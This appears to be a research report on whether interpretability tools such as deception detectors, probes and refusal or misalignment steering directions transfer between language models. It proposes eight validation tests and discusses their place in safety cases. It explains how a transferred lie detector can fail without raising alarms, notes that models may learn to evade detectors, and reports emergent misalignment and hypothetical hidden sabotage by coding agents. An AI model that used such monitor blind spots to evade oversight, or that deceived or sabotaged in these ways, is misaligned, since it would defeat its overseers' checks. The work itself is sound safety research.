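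where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is equivalent to making a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts, and then comparing the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. The two models' activations can have different lengths, and rotating or rescaling them does not change the score.

CKA mostly reflects whatever makes the activations vary most, which may be unrelated to the concept a tool detects.

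| Prompt | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| True statement in English | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| False statement in English | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| True statement in French | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| False statement in French | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

In both models, the first number gives the language. In the source, the second number is positive exactly when the statement is true. In the target, it is positive for one true statement and one false one, and every linear probe for truth on the target has an AUROC of 0.5. The CKA between the models is still 0.9999, because the first number matches across them and is much larger than the second.

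### High scores without shared reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

For each model, the paper identifies the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models were similar while processing the question but much less so while producing the answer. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

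Models were also more similar on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of hard problems, which makes their activations more alike. Whatever the cause, high similarity was not a sign that the models had found the same solution.

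The strongest evidence against CKA comes from untrained networks. Pairs of randomly initialised models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Random networks have learned nothing, but they still process the same text, and prompts that share many words probably get similar activations within each network. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them less so. At the least, a high CKA is not by itself evidence that two models have learned the same concepts.

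### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Many researchers expect models to become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In the paper's analogy to Plato's cave, images and text are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

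They measured the similarity between models using mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, such as a picture or its caption, they found the closest other items in each model's activation space and counted how many the two models shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models were also more similar to vision models.

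If the hypothesis is right that models converge as they improve, transferring tools between them should get easier. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why scores such as CKA can rise with model size even if the models are not converging. First, larger models tend to have more numbers per activation, which can raise CKA even when the activations are unrelated. For two sets of unrelated random numbers, with 4,096 numbers per activation and 200 prompts, the expected CKA is about 4,096 / (4,096 + 200), or 0.95. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

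To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items for one model, so that the activations no longer matched, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the real score so that anything within the range of chance counted as 0. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85, so the main evidence from Huh and colleagues still holds. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

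*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, but this trend faded as the researchers required the link lengths to match more closely.

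Two models can agree on which items are nearest neighbours even when no linear map connects their representations. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in another. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but no linear function maps the first set of positions to the second. So even if the Platonic hypothesis is right about which items go together, that gives little evidence about whether a particular tool will transfer.

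### What two controls for similarity can show

Armstrong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.84 between their models at middle depth, and 0.01 when they shuffled the pairs of activations. This drop shows that the score depends on both models having processed the same prompts, rather than on chance or the length of the activations. Two untrained networks would probably pass this control too, because they would process the same prompts. Comparing trained models with untrained ones shows how much of the score could come from the text and the architecture alone.

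A pair of models could pass both controls and still be a poor match for a given tool. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, average refusal recovery ranged from 2% to 102% depending on the text used to fit the map. The models were the same throughout, so their CKA could not have predicted which maps would work.

Studies also have no shared threshold for a high similarity score. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, reports that CKA with a correction for small samples peaked at about 0.2 between small models of different families, compared with 0.91 between two Llama models.

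### A probe that barely beats guessing

A team might skip similarity scores and test the probe directly on the target model. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then used each probe to make the same prediction for another model. The average accuracy was 66%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 55%, but guessing the same outcome every time is a more demanding baseline. One Gemma model got 24.5% of the problems right, so always guessing "wrong" is 75.5% accurate for that model. Across the 14 models, guessing this way is right 62.9% of the time.

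The transferred probes therefore gained about three percentage points, or 25 problems in 800. For a single pair of models, accuracy measured on 800 problems has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gain of that size could be luck. The probes beat the baseline in 78 of the 91 pairs, so luck probably doesn't explain the average gain. But the pairs are far from 91 independent tests, because they share models and problems.

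Even a real gain may not come from a shared representation of correctness, because the problems came from four benchmarks with recognisably different formats. Suppose a model gets 80% right on two of them and 40% on the other two. Always predicting "right" is 60% accurate. A probe that only distinguishes between benchmarks could predict "right" for the first two and "wrong" for the others, and reach 70% without using any information about the model's answer to a particular problem. Repeating the test within each benchmark would rule this out.

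The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers applied a probe to models whose activations have a different length. Given these doubts, a three-point gain supports at most the claim that two models encode some related information about the problems, and it could not justify using the probe as a monitor.

Usama and Chang then tested whether the models use this information by removing the directions that best predicted correctness. On the five problems that all 14 models solved, 1.5% of answers changed. There were only 70 combinations of model and problem, so a single changed answer would be 1.4%. In a larger test, with eight models and 60 to 100 problems each, 5.5% of answers changed. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode correctness but mostly do not use it.

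This conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The test covered only problems that most models could solve, where answers may be hard to change. A model might also use an internal estimate of its own correctness to decide whether to express doubt, which would not change its answer. Without a comparison with random directions, it is unclear whether 5.5% is more than removing any direction would cause. The test still illustrates a risk for transferred tools. A probe can predict something about the target from information that has little effect on the target's behaviour, just as it can within one model.

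### Emergent misalignment

The third kind of evidence, a change in behaviour, has been most misleading in research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. When GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who asked for quick ways to make money. One SAE feature, called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

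Other groups have found that fine-tunes of the same base model share such directions. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a direction from one misaligned fine-tune in the Qwen2.5 family and used it to remove misaligned behaviour from others with different training.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each fine-tuned model, they identified the five attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that moved activations furthest towards a misalignment direction. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. The table shows how often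 the models gave misaligned replies when they replaced the outputs of five heads with the base model's.

| Fine-tune | No replacement | Five selected heads | Random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, but the selected heads beat all ten random sets in every fine-tune.

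Transfer is easier here because the fine-tunes start from the same weights. Their axes and attention heads still largely correspond, so researchers don't need a map between them. But starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee transfer. Liu and Sreedhar report in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction controlling cognitive biases in one model did not transfer cleanly to a sibling trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

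### When a random direction works too

Syed tried to transfer misalignment directions between model families. He fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the same roughly 6,000 examples of insecure code. For each model, he subtracted the base model's average activation on 115 prompts from the fine-tuned model's. He measured misalignment by counting how many replies to the same prompts contained code or references to insecure code that nobody had asked for.

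Subtracting a model's own direction reduced this count by 21 to 51 replies. Syed then fitted ridge maps between the models and used them to transfer the directions. The transferred direction also had a substantial effect in six of the 12 ordered pairs. The largest effect was from Qwen to Llama, where the count fell by 46 replies (40 percentage points), from 79 to 33.

Syed's control tests cast doubt on this apparently successful transfer. In all six pairs, random directions of the same length had at least half the effect of the transferred direction. In five pairs, a direction at right angles to it did too. Syed describes the effects as comparable and concludes that the transferred directions probably worked by disrupting the target, not by acting on a shared representation of misalignment.

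Armstrong and colleagues got very different results for refusal, where random directions recovered about 1% of the native effect. In their ablation test, removing a transferred refusal direction made 33% to 54% of replies to harmful prompts unsafe, compared with 6% to 8% for random directions. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues, adding a refusal direction |
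|---|---|---|
| Text used to fit the map | 115 prompts | 5,400 questions, with or without task prompts |
| Layer | Last | Middle, or three-quarters of the way through for one model |
| Where the direction is applied | Last token of the prompt | Every token |
| Size of target models | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 1 to 72 billion parameters |

Model size is unlikely to be the reason, since refusal directions also transferred well to the two smallest target models that Armstrong and colleagues tested. Syed's small map may well have produced poor directions, but that cannot explain why random directions worked, because they never went through the map.

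Steering strength is a more likely explanation. When Syed tested each model's own direction, random directions of equal length changed at most two replies in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. In the transfer tests, random directions had large effects in the same three models, at the same layer. The random directions in the two tests could differ mainly in length, since Syed matched each one to the length of the direction he was testing. If the transferred directions were much longer than the models' own, almost any direction of that length might have changed the replies.

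The choice of layer could have made this worse. The model uses the last layer's output only to predict the next token, so changing it at the end of the prompt directly affects only the first token of the reply. A large change in any direction could replace an opening that leads to code with one that doesn't. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment at a middle layer, with more text for the maps and all directions scaled to a fixed length.

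Syed thinks transferred directions are still good enough to screen other models for misalignment, because they distinguished fine-tuned activations from base ones with 77% to 90% accuracy in five pairs. But he used the same 115 prompts to find the directions, fit the maps and test them. The direction transferred from Llama to Gemma had 93% accuracy, with a 95% interval from 8% to 97%, and steering with it had no effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, even within one model, between how well a direction separates activations and how well it steers across 50 behaviours.

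Beating a random direction does not always show that a direction is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared the direction for a task with other directions of equal length. In Llama, only the right direction had much effect. In Qwen, the right direction scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three directions that did not belong to the task scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A team that had tried only the random direction would have wrongly concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the right direction.

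### A detector that fails without raising its alarm rate

A failed detector can look normal, whereas a failed steering direction may at least visibly damage the target's output. Suppose a deception detector's scores on the source model follow two bell curves of equal width, one for honest replies and one for deceptive ones, with averages 4 standard deviations apart. If the team sets the threshold so that 1% of honest replies exceed it, the detector catches 95% of deceptive ones.

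The team transfers the detector to a new model, but the match is poor and the two averages are now only 1.6 standard deviations apart. The team resets the threshold so that 1% of the new model's replies in harmless chat exceed it, which requires no examples of lying. The detector now catches 23% of deceptive replies.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a measured transfer. With equal bell curves and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate is

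$$\Phi(d - 2.33)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, 2.33 is the distance from the honest average to the threshold, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Distance between averages | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 1% |
| 1.6 | 0.87 | 23% | 1% |
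| 0 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |

Real scores may have unequal spreads or more extreme values, which would change the detection rates. The calculation also assumes that the new model's honest replies in deployment score like its replies in harmless chat. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' separation by the distance measure, compared with 40% in this example. If this detector lost as much separation as their probes did, its detection rate would fall to between 61% and 80%.

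The usual checks could still look encouraging. If activations within each class vary equally in all directions, the distance between the class averages is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the transferred direction and the target's best one, which here is 0.4 (66 degrees). In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, so 0.4 would look like strong evidence of a match. The detector would also easily beat random directions and keep 75% of its above-chance AUROC.

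The number of alarms would not reveal the problem either. If 100 in a million conversations were deceptive, the number would fall only from about 10,094 to 10,022, which is within normal chance variation. If 10,000 were deceptive, it would fall from about 19,400 to 12,200, and a developer who trusted the detector might conclude that the new model was more honest than the old one.

If the team had kept the source model's threshold, a shift in the scores might have produced too many alarms or none, and prompted someone to investigate. Resetting the threshold is sensible, but it removes that warning. Testing the detector on 20 confirmed lies from the new model would quickly expose the failure, because a detector as good as the original should catch about 19 and the weakened one about five.

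## Tests a transferred tool should pass before it supports a safety claim

Testing a lie detector on 20 confirmed lies can reveal a serious failure but is not enough to show that the detector is reliable. Even if it catches all 20, its true detection rate could be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). Developers of a new model may not have even 20 confirmed lies, so the case for a transferred tool has to rest partly on an argument that what researchers learned from one model holds for another.

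### When a finding extends to another model

Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 and describe it as something language models do are generalising from one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, since the available ones reflect what companies and research groups chose to build. It is also unclear what counts as "the same circuit" in two models. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so heads with the same number may do different jobs in otherwise identical models.

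Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, or ways that parts of two models can match. The table applies them to induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

| Axis | What has to match | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the component does | Found in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | When in training it appears | Similar trajectories during training |
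| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | How it connects to other components | Works with a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | Its region of weight or activation space | Not among the matches Trott lists |

Trott tested two of the axes on a simpler component, heads that attend to the token just before the current one. The test used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. Trott ran ten English stories through 16 snapshots of each model and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and one curve based on the training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Their location varied much more than their timing.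 In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott didn't measure what the heads contributed to the models' predictions, so the study doesn't establish a functional match.

Anyone who transfers a tool also has to choose a layer. When Armstrong and colleagues applied Qwen2.5 72B's own refusal direction halfway through the model, it induced no refusals at any strength. The same direction made the model refuse every harmless prompt when they applied it three-quarters of the way through. A team that had tried only the halfway point might have concluded that the model has no refusal direction.

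Trott thinks two circuits probably need to match only in function to count as doing the same thing. By that standard, recovery is stronger evidence for a transferred tool than CKA or the fit of a map, because recovery describes function while the other two describe configuration. A tool can do well on either kind of measure and poorly on the other. For example, sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma steered it well without resembling Gemma's own. Developers who are short of time should prioritize measuring what the tool does in the new model.

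### Causal transportability

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when a causal effect measured in one population holds in another, which they call transportability. Joshi and colleagues suggest using it to predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in how common some condition $z$ is. The effect in the new population is then the old effect within each condition, weighted by the new frequencies:

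$$P^*(y \mid do(v)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(v), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $P^*$ refers to the new population. Suppose that steering raises refusals by 40 percentage points on short prompts and by 10 on long ones. If half of the test prompts are long, the average effect is 25 points. If 90% of the prompts in deployment are long, the expected effect is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10, or 13 points.

This correction is valid only if nothing else that matters has changed. When researchers carry a direction to another model, the layers that turn the steered activation into a reply also change. Reweighting the old model's results can't correct for this change unless the researchers assume that both models respond to the direction in the same way, which is what they need to show. They therefore need measurements from the new model, which most of the tests below require.

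### The lack of a standard

No laboratory, standards body or government appears to have adopted a standard for what interpretability evidence must show, whether from native or transferred tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on general standards for managing AI risk such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation runs its AI work but not how to validate a probe. OpenAI has said it will work voluntarily with other frontier labs on shared standards. It also supports two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

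*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require labs to show that their safeguards are adequate before they cross agreed capability thresholds. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold should be or how a lab would pass.

The eight tests below draw on published experiments, and some extend them to cases those experiments did not cover.

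### Test 1: a stated claim and scope

A claim about a transferred tool is specific enough to test if someone outside the team could say which result would refute it. "The detector works on the new model" is too vague. A testable version would be that, in English coding sessions with this snapshot of the model, the detector flags at least 95% of false answers to direct questions about what the model did, and at most 1% of true ones. Joshi and colleagues' framework requires this kind of precision.

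Writing the claim down also makes it harder to broaden later. Joshi and colleagues list common ways in which claims go beyond their evidence. Researchers may describe an effect on the prompts they tested as if it held in general. They may also treat one direction as the whole concept. But a concept may span several dimensions, and probes trained on different datasets may then find different parts of it. A detector built from false denials could transfer perfectly and still miss forms of deception that involve no denial.

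### Test 2: adequate data for the map

The coverage score can show that the text used to fit the map varies too little along the tool's direction. In Armstrong and colleagues' refusal experiments, 94% of runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered at least 80% of the native effect.

That cutoff doesn't carry over to other tools, and deception probes have no established cutoff. A developer could set one by transferring the same kind of probe between older models that have native probes, and finding the coverage below which results deteriorate. This step goes beyond the published method, but Armstrong and colleagues did refit their maps on fresh samples of prompts, which is worth copying because a small sample can be unrepresentative. The tool passes if its coverage stays above the cutoff and its results change little from one map to the next.

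### Test 3: comparison with a native tool

A transferred tool can have a clear effect but still a much smaller one than the target's own tool. Recovery measures this difference, and Sadeghi and Becker's threshold of 80% for strong transfer is a reasonable pass mark for research. For a monitor, the team should also compare how many lies the two tools catch at the same false-positive rate, since AUROC can hide a large loss in detection.

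Comparing a transferred tool with the target model's native tool is informative only if the native tool works. Armstrong and colleagues accepted a model as a target for inducing refusal only if it already refused at least half of the harmful prompts and its own direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. They added another rule for ablation after the main experiment, when removing Gemma 2 27B's own refusal direction made every reply repetitive. A safety classifier still judged 91% of those replies unsafe, so the score alone would have made the ablation look successful.

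A native tool is least likely to exist for a new model with no confirmed lies, which is also where transfer would be most useful. The developer can instead test the transfer procedure on pairs of older models that have native tools. This suggestion is an inference from the published work. Ten successes in ten pairs would show only that the procedure's success rate is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. That figure depends on the pairs being independent and the new model resembling the older ones, and Trott's point about samples applies to both assumptions.

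### Test 4: control directions

Controls show whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction or whether any direction applied at the same strength would produce it. Armstrong and colleagues used three controls, all at the same strength as the transferred tool: a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the native one, and a random direction from the source model passed through the map.

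In thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to the native one, so the first two controls are almost the same test. The mapped random direction tests more, because a map tends to send any input towards directions along which the target's activations vary a lot, and pushing activations along those may change behaviour whatever the original direction meant. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, random and mapped random directions had almost no effect on refusal, and as sentiment probes they were 52% and 48% accurate, about the same as guessing.

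Comparing the transferred tool with a single random direction is not enough. A tool that is no better than a random direction still has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 in a set of 19. A reasonable test therefore requires the tool to beat at least 19 random directions and at least 19 mapped ones, by a margin large enough to matter. For steering, directions for unrelated tasks are also worth adding. In one study within a single model, these changed behaviour more than the right direction did, while a random direction had little effect.

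### Test 5: a causal test in the target

A developer needs this test to claim that a transferred direction causes a behaviour in the new model. For example, the developer might suppress a test-awareness direction and present the result as evidence of how the model would act if it did not recognise that it was being tested. A developer who claims only that a monitor catches lies at a stated rate can skip this test, because the monitor can do that without reading a direction that the model itself uses.

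The developer should test both adding and removing the direction, since either test alone can mislead. When Armstrong and colleagues added task prompts to the map, recovery for adding the refusal direction nearly doubled, but recovery for removing it rose only from 71% to 82%. They had estimated each direction at one layer and removed it at every layer. When they instead fitted a map at each layer and removed that layer's own transferred direction, recovery rose to 101% of the equivalent native result. A low score for removing a direction may therefore reflect how researchers removed it rather than a failure to transfer.

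A direction passes if adding and removing it both change the behaviour as predicted, by clearly more than the controls do, and the model's text stays coherent. Passing this test supports the claim that the direction can be used to control the behaviour. For the claim that the model has an internal variable for the concept, Joshi and colleagues would also want the direction to work on other kinds of text, be specific to the concept, and combine predictably with the model's other computations.

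### Test 6: held-out settings

Detectors often learn patterns in their training data that have little to do with lying. A random split into training and test examples will not reveal this, because both sets contain the same patterns. The developer should instead leave whole kinds of lies out of training, such as all lies about hidden goals, and test on those. The map should likewise be tested on kinds of text that were not used to fit it. Armstrong and colleagues' maps did somewhat worse when the task prompts came from other datasets, and that result is probably the fairer measure of how a tool would perform in use.

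Researchers have shown that detectors used within one model need this test. It is a safe inference that transferred detectors need it too, since transfer adds new ways to fail. To pass, the detector should reach the stated rate in its worst held-out setting, because an average could hide a kind of lie that it nearly always misses, as happened with the Llama probe and uninstructed lies.

### Test 7: a threshold reset on the target

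The old model's threshold may not suit the new model's scores, so the developer needs to set a new one using the new model's ordinary replies. Setting it precisely takes many replies. With 1,000 replies and a target of 1% false positives, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 100,000 replies, it would be between about 0.94% and 1.06%.

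Resetting the threshold also hides any loss of separation between lies and honest replies, so the team then has to test the detector at the new threshold on confirmed lies and honest replies that were not used to set it. The detector passes if its detection rate and false-alarm rate both meet the levels the safety claim requires. This test is inferred from the arithmetic of detectors, and no published transfer study appears to have run it in full.

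In steering, the strength of the push plays the role of a threshold. Armstrong and colleagues chose the strength for each target model by observing the effect of that model's own direction, which a developer who lacks that direction cannot do. Such a developer might instead use Sadeghi and Becker's method, which matches directions by how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text.

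### Test 8: retesting after each update

Anthropic ran the same steering experiment on two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got different results, so a developer should retest a tool after further training, even on the same model. A developer should also retest if it used the detector in any way during training, because the model may have learned to evade it.

The coverage score doesn't measure changes in the target model, because it depends only on the tool, the source model and the text used to fit the map. At each snapshot, the developer could refit the map, rerun the controls and check the threshold, none of which requires confirmed lies. Before release, the developer should also repeat the labelled tests. The requirement to retest is an inference from these results and from practice in other safety-critical industries. A tool passes if it still meets the original claim, rather than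 a weaker one written after the results came in.

### How many confirmed cases are enough

Tests 6 and 7 both require confirmed lies. If a detector's true detection rate is 95%, the chance that it catches all $n$ independent lies is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. Catching 59 out of 59 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the detection rate is at least 95%. Supporting a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence requires catching 299 out of 299. If the detector misses any, the developer needs more confirmed lies to support the same claim.

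| Misses | Lies needed to support 95% detection | Lies needed to support 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The developer has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation. Planning for only the minimum of 59 cases is also a poor choice, because a detector with a true detection rate of 99% would miss at least one, and so fail the test, about 45% of the time.

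The cases must also be independent. Suppose a test set contains 60 lies, with ten paraphrases of each of six scenarios. If the detector always treats paraphrases alike, the test has only six independent cases, and a perfect score supports a detection rate of only about 61%. Choosing among tools causes a similar problem. If a team tries 20 detectors that each catch exactly 95% of lies, and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on 59 cases. The team should choose its detector using other data, then test it once on these cases.

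The same arithmetic applies to false positives. To support a claim that its false positive rate is at most 1%, a detector must flag none of 299 honest replies. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, the rate would have to be about 0.0095% for half of the alarms to be real, and supporting that rate would require testing about 31,500 honest replies without a single false alarm. Honest replies are easier to collect than lies, but a few lies mislabeled as honest could make the detector look worse than it is.

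These numbers apply only to cases like the ones in the sample. A test on 59 lies that a model was instructed to tell supports a claim only about instructed lies. A claim about several kinds of lies needs at least 59 of each. Researchers have no confirmed cases of strategic lies by a capable model that is hiding its goals, and more instructed lies can't substitute for them.

### What each use requires

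Joshi and colleagues accept that a method that works in practice may be good enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical deployment, where developers need to know why it works and when it will stop working. The table extends that distinction to three uses of a transferred tool. The assignment of tests to uses is an inference, not an established rule.

| Test | Basis | To guide research | To flag cases for review | To justify deployment |
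|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and scope | Published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Map data | Published, except for the cutoff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Native tool | Published | If one exists | If one exists | Yes, or confirmed cases from the target |
| 4. Controls | Published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Causal test | Published | For causal claims | For causal claims | For causal claims |
| 6. Held-out settings | Published within one model | No | A few | Every setting in the claim |
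| 7. Threshold | Inferred | No | Reset it | Reset it and measure both rates |
| 8. Retesting | Inferred | No | The tests without labels | All the tests |

A transferred direction is good enough to guide research if it beats its controls on the new model. Researchers only need it to help them decide where to look, and later experiments can correct mistakes.

If a transferred lie detector is used to flag cases for review, lies must be more common among the flagged cases than among the rest. The detector can miss many lies, as long as nobody treats the unflagged cases as cleared. Review also produces confirmed lies from the new model, which the developer can use to build a native tool. These lies can't be used to estimate how many the detector misses, because the detector caught all of them.

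A safety claim needs much stronger evidence if the developer would not deploy the model without the detector, or would drop another safeguard because of it. In those cases, no one else is in a position to catch a lie the detector misses. The detector needs to pass every test that applies to the claim, with enough confirmed cases of each kind of lie the claim covers. No transferred deception detector appears to have met that standard.

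### How this evidence enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives it four components (an argument, evidence, objectives and a scope) and requires its conclusion to be about outcomes. A statement that the developer tested the model with the best available techniques is therefore not enough. By that standard, running a deception probe does not support a safety case until someone explains what the results imply about harm.

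British regulators and industry used safety cases first, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that they have since spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise buildings. In these fields, a safety case stays in use from the start of development until the system is retired, which is one reason Test 8 requires retesting.

A developer who wants to let staff use a new model as a coding agent might make the top-level claim that the agent will not cause serious harm through hidden sabotage. That claim could rest partly on overseers noticing sabotage in time, which could rest partly on a detector flagging at least 95% of the agent's false answers when someone asks what it has done. The argument also assumes that someone will ask, that a sabotaging agent would answer falsely, that it would represent the answer as false, and that its lies would be no harder to catch than those in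 the tests. The detector's test results support none of these assumptions. Cooney and colleagues' sketch of how lie-detector evidence could support a claim of absence depends on a similar argument about the difficulty of the test cases.

A detector is usually only one of several safeguards, and the combination is hard to evaluate. A detector that misses 5% of sabotage and a monitor of the agent's actions that misses 20% would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 5% if everything the detector misses is also subtle enough to get past the monitor. The developer has to measure the overlap or assume the worse figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which developers accept that some doubt is unavoidable but must examine whatever remains. That would include doubt about any kind of lie the detector was not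 tested on.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary of the guidelines by the journalist 卜, reports that someone outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissent looking for flaws in it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and if a new problem could invalidate it, a plan to pause training takes effect.

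In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by staff, and public release. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. When staff start using a model outside the sandbox, the model can access the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code, and the company relies more on its alignment. A transferred detector would be most useful at that point, when the model is new and tools built for it may not be ready.

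A dissenter could challenge interpretability evidence by proposing a rival explanation for the detector's scores or naming a kind of lie missing from the tests. Auditors would need access to activations, or at least the right to have the developer run tests they choose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Apollo and Goodfire have both published interpretability research, so they should know what access and tests to request.

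### Whether strict tests would waste useful evidence

One objection is that requiring these tests would deprive overseers of evidence they need. When a new model is ready, a transferred detector may be the only tool that reads its activations. If a developer has to find 59 confirmed lies of each kind before using it, the detector will go unused during the period when it could help most. The developer would probably rely instead on the model's written reasoning, which may be less reliable and may never have undergone comparable tests.

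The objection is right about use but not about claims. Developers can still run a weak detector under these tests, and the grading allows one for review. But a weak detector can't show that a model is honest, because even when a flag is strong evidence of a lie, the absence of one can be almost no evidence of honesty. The detector in the earlier example caught 23% of lies with 1% false positives. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's denial is false, a flag from this detector raises that probability to about 72%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 8%.

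Even as an alarm, the detector must pass some of the tests. If its false-positive rate on this kind of question were 10% instead of 1%, a flag would raise the probability of a lie only to about 20%. The developer can check that rate without any confirmed lies if it has honest answers to similar questions.

Any monitor that a safety claim relies on, including a chain-of-thought monitor, should meet the same requirements for scope, held-out settings and sample sizes as an interpretability tool. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to use untested chain-of-thought monitors instead of validated interpretability tools.
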